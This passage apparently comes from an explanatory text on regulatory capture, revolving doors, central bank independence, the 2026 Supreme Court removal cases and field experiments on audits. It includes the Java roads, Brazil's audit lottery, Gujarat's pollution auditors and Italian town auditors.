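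Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a different regulator. Under *weak capture*, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it. Closing a weakly captured food inspectorate would therefore leave the public worse off.

Their third requirement is the hardest to meet, since companies seldom write down what they expect in return for a favour. Most statistical studies can show that officials' decisions lean towards a company, and sometimes that the officials had a reason to lean, but not what the company intended.

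### How an industry pays for silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) describes a mechanism that doesn't require the regulator to lie. For example, a water company's costs might be either £80 million or £100 million a year. The company knows which figure is right, but the legislature doesn't, so the legislature must let the company collect £100 million from customers unless someone proves that its costs are lower. The legislature employs a regulator to look for that proof.

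If the regulator finds it and publishes, the company's income falls by £20 million a year. If she says nothing, nobody can tell that she found anything, because even an honest search sometimes fails. Her silence is therefore worth up to £20 million a year to the company.

The company can't hand the regulator the money, but it can offer her a job later, freedom from lawsuits and complaints to ministers, or the good opinion of people she admires. These benefits cost the company more than they are worth to her. If it must spend £4 to provide something she values at £1, £20 million of spending gives her the equivalent of £5 million.

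To outbid the company, the legislature would have to pay her £5 million for each discovery, which no legislature would do. Laffont and Tirole's other answer is to make the secret less valuable. Suppose the company may collect £50 million plus half of what it actually spends. It still breaks even if its costs are £100 million. If they are £80 million, it collects £90 million, so the regulator's silence is worth £10 million to it, and the most it can offer her falls to £2.5 million. But a company that keeps only half of each pound it saves has less reason to cut waste, so the threat of capture makes regulation less efficient even if nobody ever takes a bribe.

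In this model an industry has power over the regulator only when it gains from hiding information. A company whose true costs are £100 million wants the proof published, so it has no reason to pay the regulator. Capture of this kind would mostly consist of inspections not made and questions not asked, and outsiders would find little evidence of it. A consumer group with its own engineers would help, because the company would then have to pay both the group and the regulator to keep quiet.

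Regulators may be influenced without being offered anything. In his chapter on *cultural capture* in Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak argues that regulators come to share the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Bank supervisors may accept a banker's account of risk because the banker seems cleverer and better paid, perhaps without noticing. It is hard to say whether this meets the intent requirement in Carpenter and Moss's test, because a bank that invites supervisors to conferences has some purpose in doing so but may not intend them to adopt its views.

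### The revolving door

Researchers can observe jobs better than the other rewards that businesses give regulators. The *revolving door* is the movement of people between a regulator and the businesses that deal with it. Former officials clearly have something to sell. *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), followed lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator and found that their revenue fell by 24% on average when the senator left office. The lobbyists still had what they had learned about legislation, so clients must have been paying for the connection. This does not show that the lobbyists did anyone favours while in government.

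Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied whether US patent examiners favour their future employers. Many examiners leave to join law firms that apply for patents on clients' behalf. Each examiner decides applications from many firms, so they could compare how the same person treated a future employer and other firms. Examiners granted about 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

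Patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them, and also towards other firms where they might plausibly have wanted a job. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring. This pattern makes it less likely that firms simply hired examiners who already liked their work. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that examiners were letting weaker applications through. This is good evidence that the prospect of a job swayed examiners, but there is no evidence that firms asked for leniency, so Tabakovic and Wollmann call their results only suggestive of capture.

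The prospect of future jobs may have made another group of officials stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC sued the chief executive personally. Overall, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had been more aggressive, although there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. The SEC does not assign cases at random, so ambitious lawyers may have had stronger cases to begin with.

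How an official can win a private job depends on what the employer wants. A patent firm wants patents, and it can see which examiner granted them. A firm that defends companies wants somebody who can win difficult cases, and an official can best show this by winning some against the firm's own clients. Strict enforcement also leads companies to buy more legal advice. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found a similar pattern among bank supervisors, more of whom moved to private jobs when enforcement was intense. That gives supervisors another bad incentive, to make the rules so complicated that banks need to hire them.

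Regulators' leniency does not always come from hopes of a job in the industry. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed timetable. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks in states with more lenient supervisors had more bad loans and failed more often. The researchers found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

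A cooling-off period, like the one proposed for India's judges, would make experts harder to recruit and give the SEC lawyers less reason to show their skill. US federal law has a narrower rule, which bars officials from cases involving a firm with which they are discussing a job. That rule would have missed much of the patent examiners' leniency, which went to firms that had not yet offered them anything.

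### The case for independent central banks

The economic case for independence is most developed for central banks, which set interest rates and so influence inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-meaning government that is free to act as it likes can end up with a worse result than one that has limited its own choices.

Suppose each point of inflation above what people expect lowers unemployment by one point, because wages lag behind prices. The government dislikes inflation but wants unemployment four points below its normal level. It gives each year a penalty equal to the square of the inflation rate plus the square of the gap between unemployment and its target.

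| | Inflation | Unemployment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises no inflation and keeps its word | 0% | normal | 16 |
| It breaks its promise once, by surprise | 2% | 2 points below normal | 8 |
| People have learned what to expect | 4% | normal | 32 |
| A strict central banker decides | 1% | normal | 17 |

If people believe a promise of no inflation, the government does best to break it, because surprise inflation lowers unemployment. But once people expect 2%, they set their wages accordingly, and the government needs 3% to surprise them. This continues until inflation reaches 4%, when another surprise would do more harm than good. Unemployment is then back to normal, and the public has higher inflation with no benefit. The government in this example wants what the public wants, so choosing better politicians would not help. Elections add a selfish motive, since unemployment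 may fall before the vote and prices rise after it.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Kenneth Rogoff, 1985) proposes giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the last row of the table, the banker gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does. She is less tempted to cause surprise inflation, people know this, and inflation settles at 1%.

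A strict central banker also does less in a crisis. Suppose a slump would raise unemployment by four points. A banker with the public's own priorities would let inflation rise by two points, which would limit the rise in unemployment to two points. The strict banker lets inflation rise by only 0.8 points, and unemployment rises by 3.2. Rogoff concluded that the best central banker is stricter on inflation than the public but still cares about unemployment. The arrangement works only if the government can't overrule or dismiss her when she becomes inconvenient.

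### Inflation under independent central banks

Early evidence seemed to support the idea. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, how often the central bank's governor was replaced was a better predictor of inflation, since many governments dismissed governors whatever the law said.

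The link between independent central banks and low inflation is a correlation, and countries that hate inflation may both keep prices stable and set up independent central banks. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen argued that this is what happened. Banks and other lenders lose from inflation. He found that where they had political influence, inflation was low and the central bank was independent, and that the law granting independence had no separate effect on inflation.

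Studies that follow countries through reforms give mixed evidence on whether central bank independence lowers inflation. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, expected a new central bank law to have little effect where governments already behaved well or could ignore the law. Inflation fell mainly in the countries in between. They also found signs that some governments that lost control of monetary policy spent more instead. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited*, allowed the effect of independence on inflation to differ between more than 100 countries and found an effect in only a minority. But Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective than We Thought*, used newer data on 118 developing countries and found that greater legal independence was associated with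 lower inflation.

It may be better to measure political pressure than the law. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel (2024) used archives to count personal contacts between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Some contacts are innocent, so he used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to identify the ones that involved pressure. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by more than 8% without raising output. This estimate depends heavily on evidence from Nixon's presidency.

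Traders behave as if political pressure on the Federal Reserve works. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi et al., 2023) examined the minutes around tweets in which Donald Trump criticised the Fed, and found that traders then expected lower interest rates. The tweets almost certainly caused the shift, because little else changes within minutes, but the study measured traders' expectations rather than the votes of the Fed's rate-setting committee.

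Overall, the newer work supports shielding interest rates from politicians, though the benefit is smaller and less reliable than the early charts implied. These findings do not apply directly to other regulators, because an agency that polices advertising or mergers has no equivalent of surprise inflation. The argument for making such agencies independent is that they can reward or ruin particular companies, and a politician may want to use them to do either.

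### From Humphrey to Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, is one such agency. It polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Five commissioners run it, serving seven-year terms, and by statute a president could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

William Humphrey became an FTC commissioner in 1925, after giving up his seat in Congress for a failed run for the Senate. Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* recounts that he was close to timber companies in the north-west, which had recently received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal, his economic programme, and did not allege any of the three statutory causes for dismissal. Humphrey sued but died before the case ended, and his executor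 continued it to recover his unpaid salary.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for the executor. It still accepted that presidents may freely dismiss officials who exercise executive power, as it had held in a 1926 case about a postmaster. But it reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so Congress could protect the commissioners from dismissal at will. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

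When Trump began his second term in January 2025, three of the FTC's commissioners were Democrats. The chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary. In March Trump dismissed the other two, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He cited none of the statutory causes for removal. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

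Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. In his view, the FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. He reasoned that the president must answer for these acts and can do so only if he can dismiss the people who perform them. The public then knows "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly.

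Roberts also denied that the old arrangement had taken politics out of the agency. Commissioners whom the president can't dismiss still need money and legislation from Congress, so protecting them from the president tends to make them more responsive to Congress. If he is right, independence mainly moved political control of the agency from the president to Congress, which made it harder for voters to identify who was in control.

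Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied, for the three dissenters, that presidents already had plenty of influence. They chose the chair, shaped the budget and could dismiss a commissioner for real failings, and the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next. Congress wanted accountability to the president, but it also wanted stability, expertise and fair treatment, and it feared agencies that could punish a president's enemies and do favours for his allies.

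Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of that fear. Congress gave these agencies very broad powers on the understanding that the president would not control them, and now he does. Gorsuch pointed out that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but not also a new rule from a second and a prosecution by a third. He wanted the courts to cut back the agencies' powers, since a president can veto any law that would do so.

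Roberts's argument about accountability depends on how well voters can hold a president to account. They judge a president on war, taxes and much else, and few will change their vote over a merger. Trump was also in his last permitted term, so voters could punish only his party. On the other hand, voters could not have removed Humphrey, who would have kept his post until his term ended despite his friends in the timber industry.

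The ruling can both reduce capture and make it easier. A president can now dismiss a captured commissioner on his first day in office. He can also dismiss a strict one because a donor asked him to, and a donor who can influence the president no longer needs to win over a majority of five commissioners from two parties. Neither the old rule nor the new one affects what jobs commissioners take after they leave.

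According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress could still require more than a bare majority for an agency's important decisions, so that at least one member from the other party would have to agree. But if the president dismisses everyone from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC, the agency can't make those decisions, which would suit an industry that prefers no regulation.

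### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may dismiss one only "for cause". President Joe Biden had appointed Lisa Cook to a term that runs until 2038. In August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the federal housing finance regulator, publicly accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get cheaper mortgages. Five days later Trump, who had been pressing the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, announced that he was dismissing her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

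In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to reply. He had posted online that she must resign, with a link to a news article, and the government argued that this was enough notice.

Roberts, again for the majority, also explained why the reason for dismissal must be substantial. If any alleged misstep were enough, the risk of dismissal would weigh on a governor "as [s]he decided what to say and how to vote". The threat of dismissal can therefore sway a whole board even if the president never carries it out. For Roberts, the issue is whether the stated cause shows unfitness for the job or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Since a president's motive is hard to prove, the majority told courts to look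 at how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the board exercises executive power "free from accountability". He read the Constitution and *Slaughter* as allowing the president to dismiss its members at will. The majority replied that the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were largely beyond the president's control because the founders feared that governments would manipulate money for short-term gain. Thomas pointed out that those banks did not regulate anybody, whereas the Federal Reserve supervises much of the banking system. The other three dissenters did not join him on this. They thought the majority had decided too much at an early stage of the case.

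The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that deal with money should escape the general rule. Economics supplies part of an answer, since the temptation to create surprise inflation is specific to money. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made this point in *Cook*, noting that politicians gain from quick growth while stable prices need patience. But her argument applies better to interest rates than to bank supervision, where the danger is the ordinary one of capture. Commercial banks own the Federal Reserve's 12 regional banks, whose presidents help to set interest rates. Since 2010 the directors who represent those commercial banks have had no vote in choosing the presidents, which is a small protection against influence from the industry rather than from the White House.

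The court had left Trump free to try again with a fairer procedure, and he did. In August 2026 a White House aide wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her until 26 August to respond (Fortune, 2026). Her lawyers replied that he had no legitimate ground to dismiss her (Axios, *Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her, with a hearing at the White House on 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased".

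The hearing was postponed to December. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported on 17 November that Cook had declined to appear, saying the committee had already made up its mind. If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether the accusation is true, and whether a mortgage application from before she joined the board makes her unfit to set interest rates.

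## Audits and who chooses the auditor

In classical Athens, every magistrate's year in office ended with an inquiry called the *euthyna*. Auditors went through his accounts, and any citizen could then accuse him of misconduct. He couldn't leave the territory or give away property until the inquiry was over. Spain held a similar inquiry, the *residencia*, when officials in Castile and its American colonies left their posts. A judge invited complaints from the public, and the official had to stay in the area until the judge had heard them. Athens chose its auditors by lot, but the judge in a residencia was often the official's successor, who might blame him for everything that was wrong or go easy on him in the hope of similar treatment later.

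An *audit* is an examination of accounts or conduct by someone other than the person responsible for them. Researchers can test whether audits make officials more honest, and whether it matters who picks the auditor, because several governments have chosen at random either who is audited or who picks the auditor.

### Roads in Java

In 2003 a national programme was paying for hundreds of Indonesian villages to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village government's usual annual budget. Olken ran an experiment in 608 of these villages (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). After the villages received their grants but before they started building, he told a randomly chosen group that government auditors would definitely inspect the project. For the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

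To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much material they contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers for their prices and villagers what wages they had received. He used these figures to estimate what each road had actually cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Some gravel is always lost during building, so he also had test roads built without any theft to measure the normal loss.

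On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. But almost 20% was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. In Becker and Stigler's formula, theft is never profitable when detection is certain, so the auditors must have failed to detect much of the theft. Most of their findings concerned faulty procedures and would not have proved a crime. Prosecutions were also rare. The officials' main risk was embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting.

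Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption can replace another. Auditors can measure how much gravel was used, but they can't easily object to the hiring of a relative who did the work.

Olken tried using the villagers themselves as monitors. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to meetings where officials accounted for the spending, and in others the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the share of money that went missing hardly changed on average. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, but materials made up about three-quarters of the spending, so the overall effect was small. A labourer knows whether he was paid and has a good reason to complain if he wasn't, while each villager loses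 very little from a thin layer of gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from giving them mainly to their supporters.

### Brazil's lottery

Since 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen which towns to audit by a public draw, held together with the national lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each town, checking how it spent its federal money and whether the schools and clinics in the accounts exist. The comptroller publishes the report and sends it to prosecutors. In any one draw a town's chance of selection was about 1.3%. *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, puts the chance over a mayor's four-year term at between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state.

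*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared towns undergoing their first audit with towns that had been audited before. The earlier audits were assigned at random, and both groups faced the same risk of another audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the towns audited before, but mismanagement, such as misfiled documents, was no lower.

Since the risk of an audit was the same in both groups, the first audit seems to have changed the consequences mayors expected from a second one. Avis and colleagues considered several explanations. Voters might have replaced corrupt mayors with honest ones, or better candidates might have stood. Mayors who wanted re-election might have feared exposure. Mayors might also have feared prosecution and disgrace, which can worry even those who have reached the two-term limit. The researchers fitted a model of mayors' choices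 to the data and attributed 94% of the fall to consequences other than losing an election. J-PAL attributes 72% to the legal threat, so the exact share clearly depends on how the researchers set up the model.

An earlier audit also made a town about 20% more likely to experience police action or a conviction. The increase was only half a percentage point from a base of 3%, but it amounts to roughly 30 extra cases on top of 140. J-PAL adds that this effect was largely concentrated in places with a judicial district, so an audit is a much weaker threat where no court is nearby to act on it.

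Avis and colleagues also used their model to estimate the effects of other changes. Making the legal and personal consequences of corruption 5% more severe would reduce it by about 20%. A 5-percentage-point increase in the chance that voters find out would reduce it by 9% among first-term mayors and 1% among those in their last term. Increasing the value of the job by the amount the average mayor steals would reduce it by only 3%. These are simulations, but the last result fits the evidence that higher pay does little unless officials are likely to get caught.

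News of audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring towns that had local radio, by about 7.5% for each additional audited neighbour. Researchers found no such effect in towns without local media.

The threat of an audit can reduce waste and corruption before any auditor arrives. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brazil's comptroller told 120 towns in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, audits that the government published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but it had returned by later rounds. Politicians there could predict the audits, while Brazilian mayors can't because towns are chosen by lottery.

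Audits don't seem to have led Brazilian mayors to help their friends in other ways. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and Government Hiring Practices*, found that towns audited in the first lotteries later had about 12% fewer employees, relative to population, hired without a competitive examination. Total staff fell by about 6%, with no measurable change in public services. In Java, by contrast, the hiring of relatives rose. One possible reason is that Javanese officials knew which project the auditors would inspect, while Brazilian mayors couldn't tell what the next team would look at.

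Audits do not always work. In a preregistered field experiment, De La O, Fernández-Vázquez and Martel García (2023) found that federal and state audits did not increase compliance with the rules of a grant programme for town infrastructure.

### Factories that hire their own auditors

The government sent the auditors in Java and Brazil, but in many other systems the people under audit hire them. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

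Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently making up the readings. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), well below the cost of taking and testing the samples. The regulator didn't trust the reports and hardly used them, and factory owners went to court to get rid of the requirement, partly on the grounds that nobody followed up on the audits.

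*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the regulator in 473 factories. They made four changes for a randomly chosen half of the factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the roughly 24,000 that other factories paid. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

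Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that 29% of the audits there falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

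About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured the factories' pollution directly. Factories under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) less than the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so these factories risked the most if auditors reported honestly.

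### Why the parts can't be separated

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few per group to detect most differences. Reporting improved further in the second year, which is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately.

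They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If the fee rises but nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a payment from the factory. If engineers repeat the readings but factories still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient still get more work. If auditors are assigned by lottery but the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, they will go on inventing figures. A government that copied only one of the changes might therefore get much less than a quarter of the benefit.

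Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. An honest audit cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more than inventing the figures, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old price. The average auditor therefore made less profit on an honest audit at the new fee than on an invented one at the old price, although this varied between firms. The fee made honest work affordable, and the repeat checks and the draw gave auditors a reason to do it.

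India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, set up a system of certified auditors and provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The auditors will work alongside existing regulators. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that the rules are unclear about who holds authority and not open enough to the public. If Duflo and colleagues are right about how these measures work together, random assignment will do little unless the fee covers the sampling and someone repeats the auditors' readings.

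### Auditors for Italian towns

Italy now assigns town auditors at random across most of the country. Every Italian town must have professional auditors, who review its accounts and advise it on its budget over a three-year term. The town council used to appoint them. Because the mayor's party controls the council, the mayor chose them in practice and could reappoint them for a second term. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government switched to a random draw. A local office of the interior ministry draws three names for each post from a list of qualified accountants, and the town must offer the post to them in the order drawn. About 20% of those drawn first turn the job down, often because they live far away.

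The change took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between December 2012 and 2015. The terms had started at different times for historical reasons unrelated to the reform, and mayors couldn't alter them. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore compare towns that already had an auditor chosen by lot with towns still waiting for one.

| | Chosen by the mayor | Chosen by lot |
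|---|---|---|
| Auditors reappointed for a second term | 57% | 1% |
| Auditors living in the town they audited | 31% | under 1% |
| Auditors sharing a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

Towns with an auditor chosen by lot increased their budget surplus by about 8%, or €16 per resident, and their debt repayments by a similar proportion, without cutting spending. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20% because they collected it on more property, not because they raised the rate. A mayor may prefer not to collect tax from voters on undeclared houses, and an auditor who hopes for another term is unlikely to insist on it.

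Vannutelli found several signs that the old relationships had mattered. The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second than where the auditor had been in a second. It was also larger when the new auditor lived at least an hour away. But it increased with the new auditor's expertise too, which suggests a trade-off, since a stranger has less reason to be lenient but may not know where to look. The Italian law deals with this by requiring more experience of auditors in larger towns. In towns of more than 15,000 people, they must have at least ten years' experience as accountants and two earlier appointments as town auditors.

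Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that the towns' reported finances got worse, with lower surpluses and more towns showing signs of financial distress. They interpret this as evidence that the new auditors made the accounts more truthful. In support, they use Benford's law, a pattern in many collections of real figures, where about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9. Invented figures often don't fit the pattern. After the reform, the accounts fitted it better in central and southern Italy, where most of the worsening happened, but there was no such change across the country as a whole.

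These two results are hard to reconcile. Vannutelli leaves grants from other levels of government and interest payments out of her measure of the surplus, while Barone and colleagues include them. Barone and colleagues also compare against towns in regions that had not adopted the draw, which Vannutelli does not. Either difference might explain why the results point in opposite directions. On both accounts, the auditors whom mayors chose were too lenient. For Vannutelli, this let mayors neglect tax collection, and for Barone and colleagues, it let them hide how bad their towns' finances were.

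Politicians noticed the change. In December 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government, the larger towns regained the right to choose the head of their auditors' committee.

### Auditors whom politicians appoint

Auditors may favour whoever appointed them even when nobody can dismiss them, as Brazil's state audit courts show. These courts, which are separate from the federal comptroller's lottery, judge the yearly accounts of every town in their state. Each has seven councillors, who serve until a compulsory retirement age. The state legislature picks four of them with few restrictions. The governor picks one freely and two from shortlists of career prosecutors and auditors. When a councillor is away or a seat is empty, a career official hired through open competition fills in.

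A mayor whose accounts are rejected can be fined and, under a later law, banned from elected office for eight years. The courts assign each town's accounts by lot to a councillor, who proposes a verdict. The other councillors nearly always accept it, and in Pernambuco they disagreed less than 1% of the time.

*Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016) uses these lotteries to compare the councillors. It covers 22,542 cases from six states between 2000 and 2009. The courts rejected about a quarter of the accounts, but some councillors rejected fewer than 5% and others more than 70%, partly because the states differ so much.

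Councillors whom politicians had appointed with few restrictions rejected accounts less often than career officials did. The average difference was modest, but these councillors were much more lenient towards mayors from the party that had appointed them. Even career officials whom the governor had picked from a shortlist were more lenient than those who had never needed a politician's approval. Cases were assigned by lottery, so the difference can't be due to politicians' appointees getting easier ones.

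The lottery doesn't show why the appointees were lenient. Some may have been repaying a favour. But most councillors had been elected politicians, according to a report that Hidalgo and colleagues cite, and they may have sympathised with mayors who struggle with complicated rules, or known them personally. Those who appointed them may also have chosen people who were already lenient. Secure tenure can stop a governor from punishing an auditor for a strict decision, but it doesn't help if the auditor was lenient when appointed.

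### What auditors count

Even honest, independent auditors can make matters worse if they check the wrong things. Chilean public bodies can buy through an open auction, in which any qualified firm may bid, or directly from a supplier they choose. Auctions make favouritism harder, and the government had been urging officials to use them more.

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studies what happened after the national comptroller audited a public body. The comptroller's selection process used cutoffs, and bodies just above a cutoff were more likely to be audited than bodies just below it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a difference between them is probably due to the audits.

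The audited bodies moved away from auctions and towards direct contracts, which surprised the comptroller's managers. Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies. Fewer suppliers competed, and the contracts went more often to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices also appear to have risen.

The reason was the auditors' checklist, which contained 53 possible checks that applied especially to auctions but only four to seven for a direct contract. Suppose an official has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step that an auditor might check. An auditor who made all 53 checks would have a 66% chance of finding at least one mistake in an auction. With five checks on a direct contract, the chance would be less than 10%. An honest official who has been through one audit learns to avoid auctions. In practice, auditors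 did not make every possible check, but they still made more than twice as many on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions.

Formal penalties for these infractions were fairly rare, but 73% of the purchasing officials surveyed said the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5% of their next year's income. They worried about their careers, what other people would think of them and what they would think of themselves. None of this requires corruption, and Chile was one of the least corrupt countries in the world at the time. Like the restaurant inspector who earned more by making quick visits, these officials responded to what somebody was measuring.

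Gerardino and colleagues suggest changing the checklist, auditing direct contracts more often, or punishing mistakes in them more heavily. A comptroller could also give auctions credit for the errors their openness prevents. Losing bidders already have a reason to complain if something looks wrong, so an auction needs fewer outside checks than a contract an official signs with a friend.

### Company auditors after Enron

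The largest audit market, for company accounts, still works much like Gujarat's old system. Shareholders rely on a company's accounts, which an outside accounting firm certifies, but the company hires and pays that firm. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American campaign group POGO, notes that a big company can pay its auditors tens of millions of dollars a year and can also fire them.

Enron, an energy company in Texas, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Andersen's staff destroyed documents, a jury convicted the firm in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

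Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Until then, accountants had largely policed themselves. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to somebody else after five years. A committee of directors who are not company managers must now hire, pay and supervise the auditor.

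| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | A draw | A central fund | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings |
| Italian towns since the reform | A draw | The town, within national limits | The National Court of Auditors |
| American listed companies | A committee of directors | The company | The oversight board |

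It is better for the committee to choose the auditor than for managers to do so, but the committee's members are officials too. They may have approved the strategy that looks successful in the accounts, and many hope to stay on the board.

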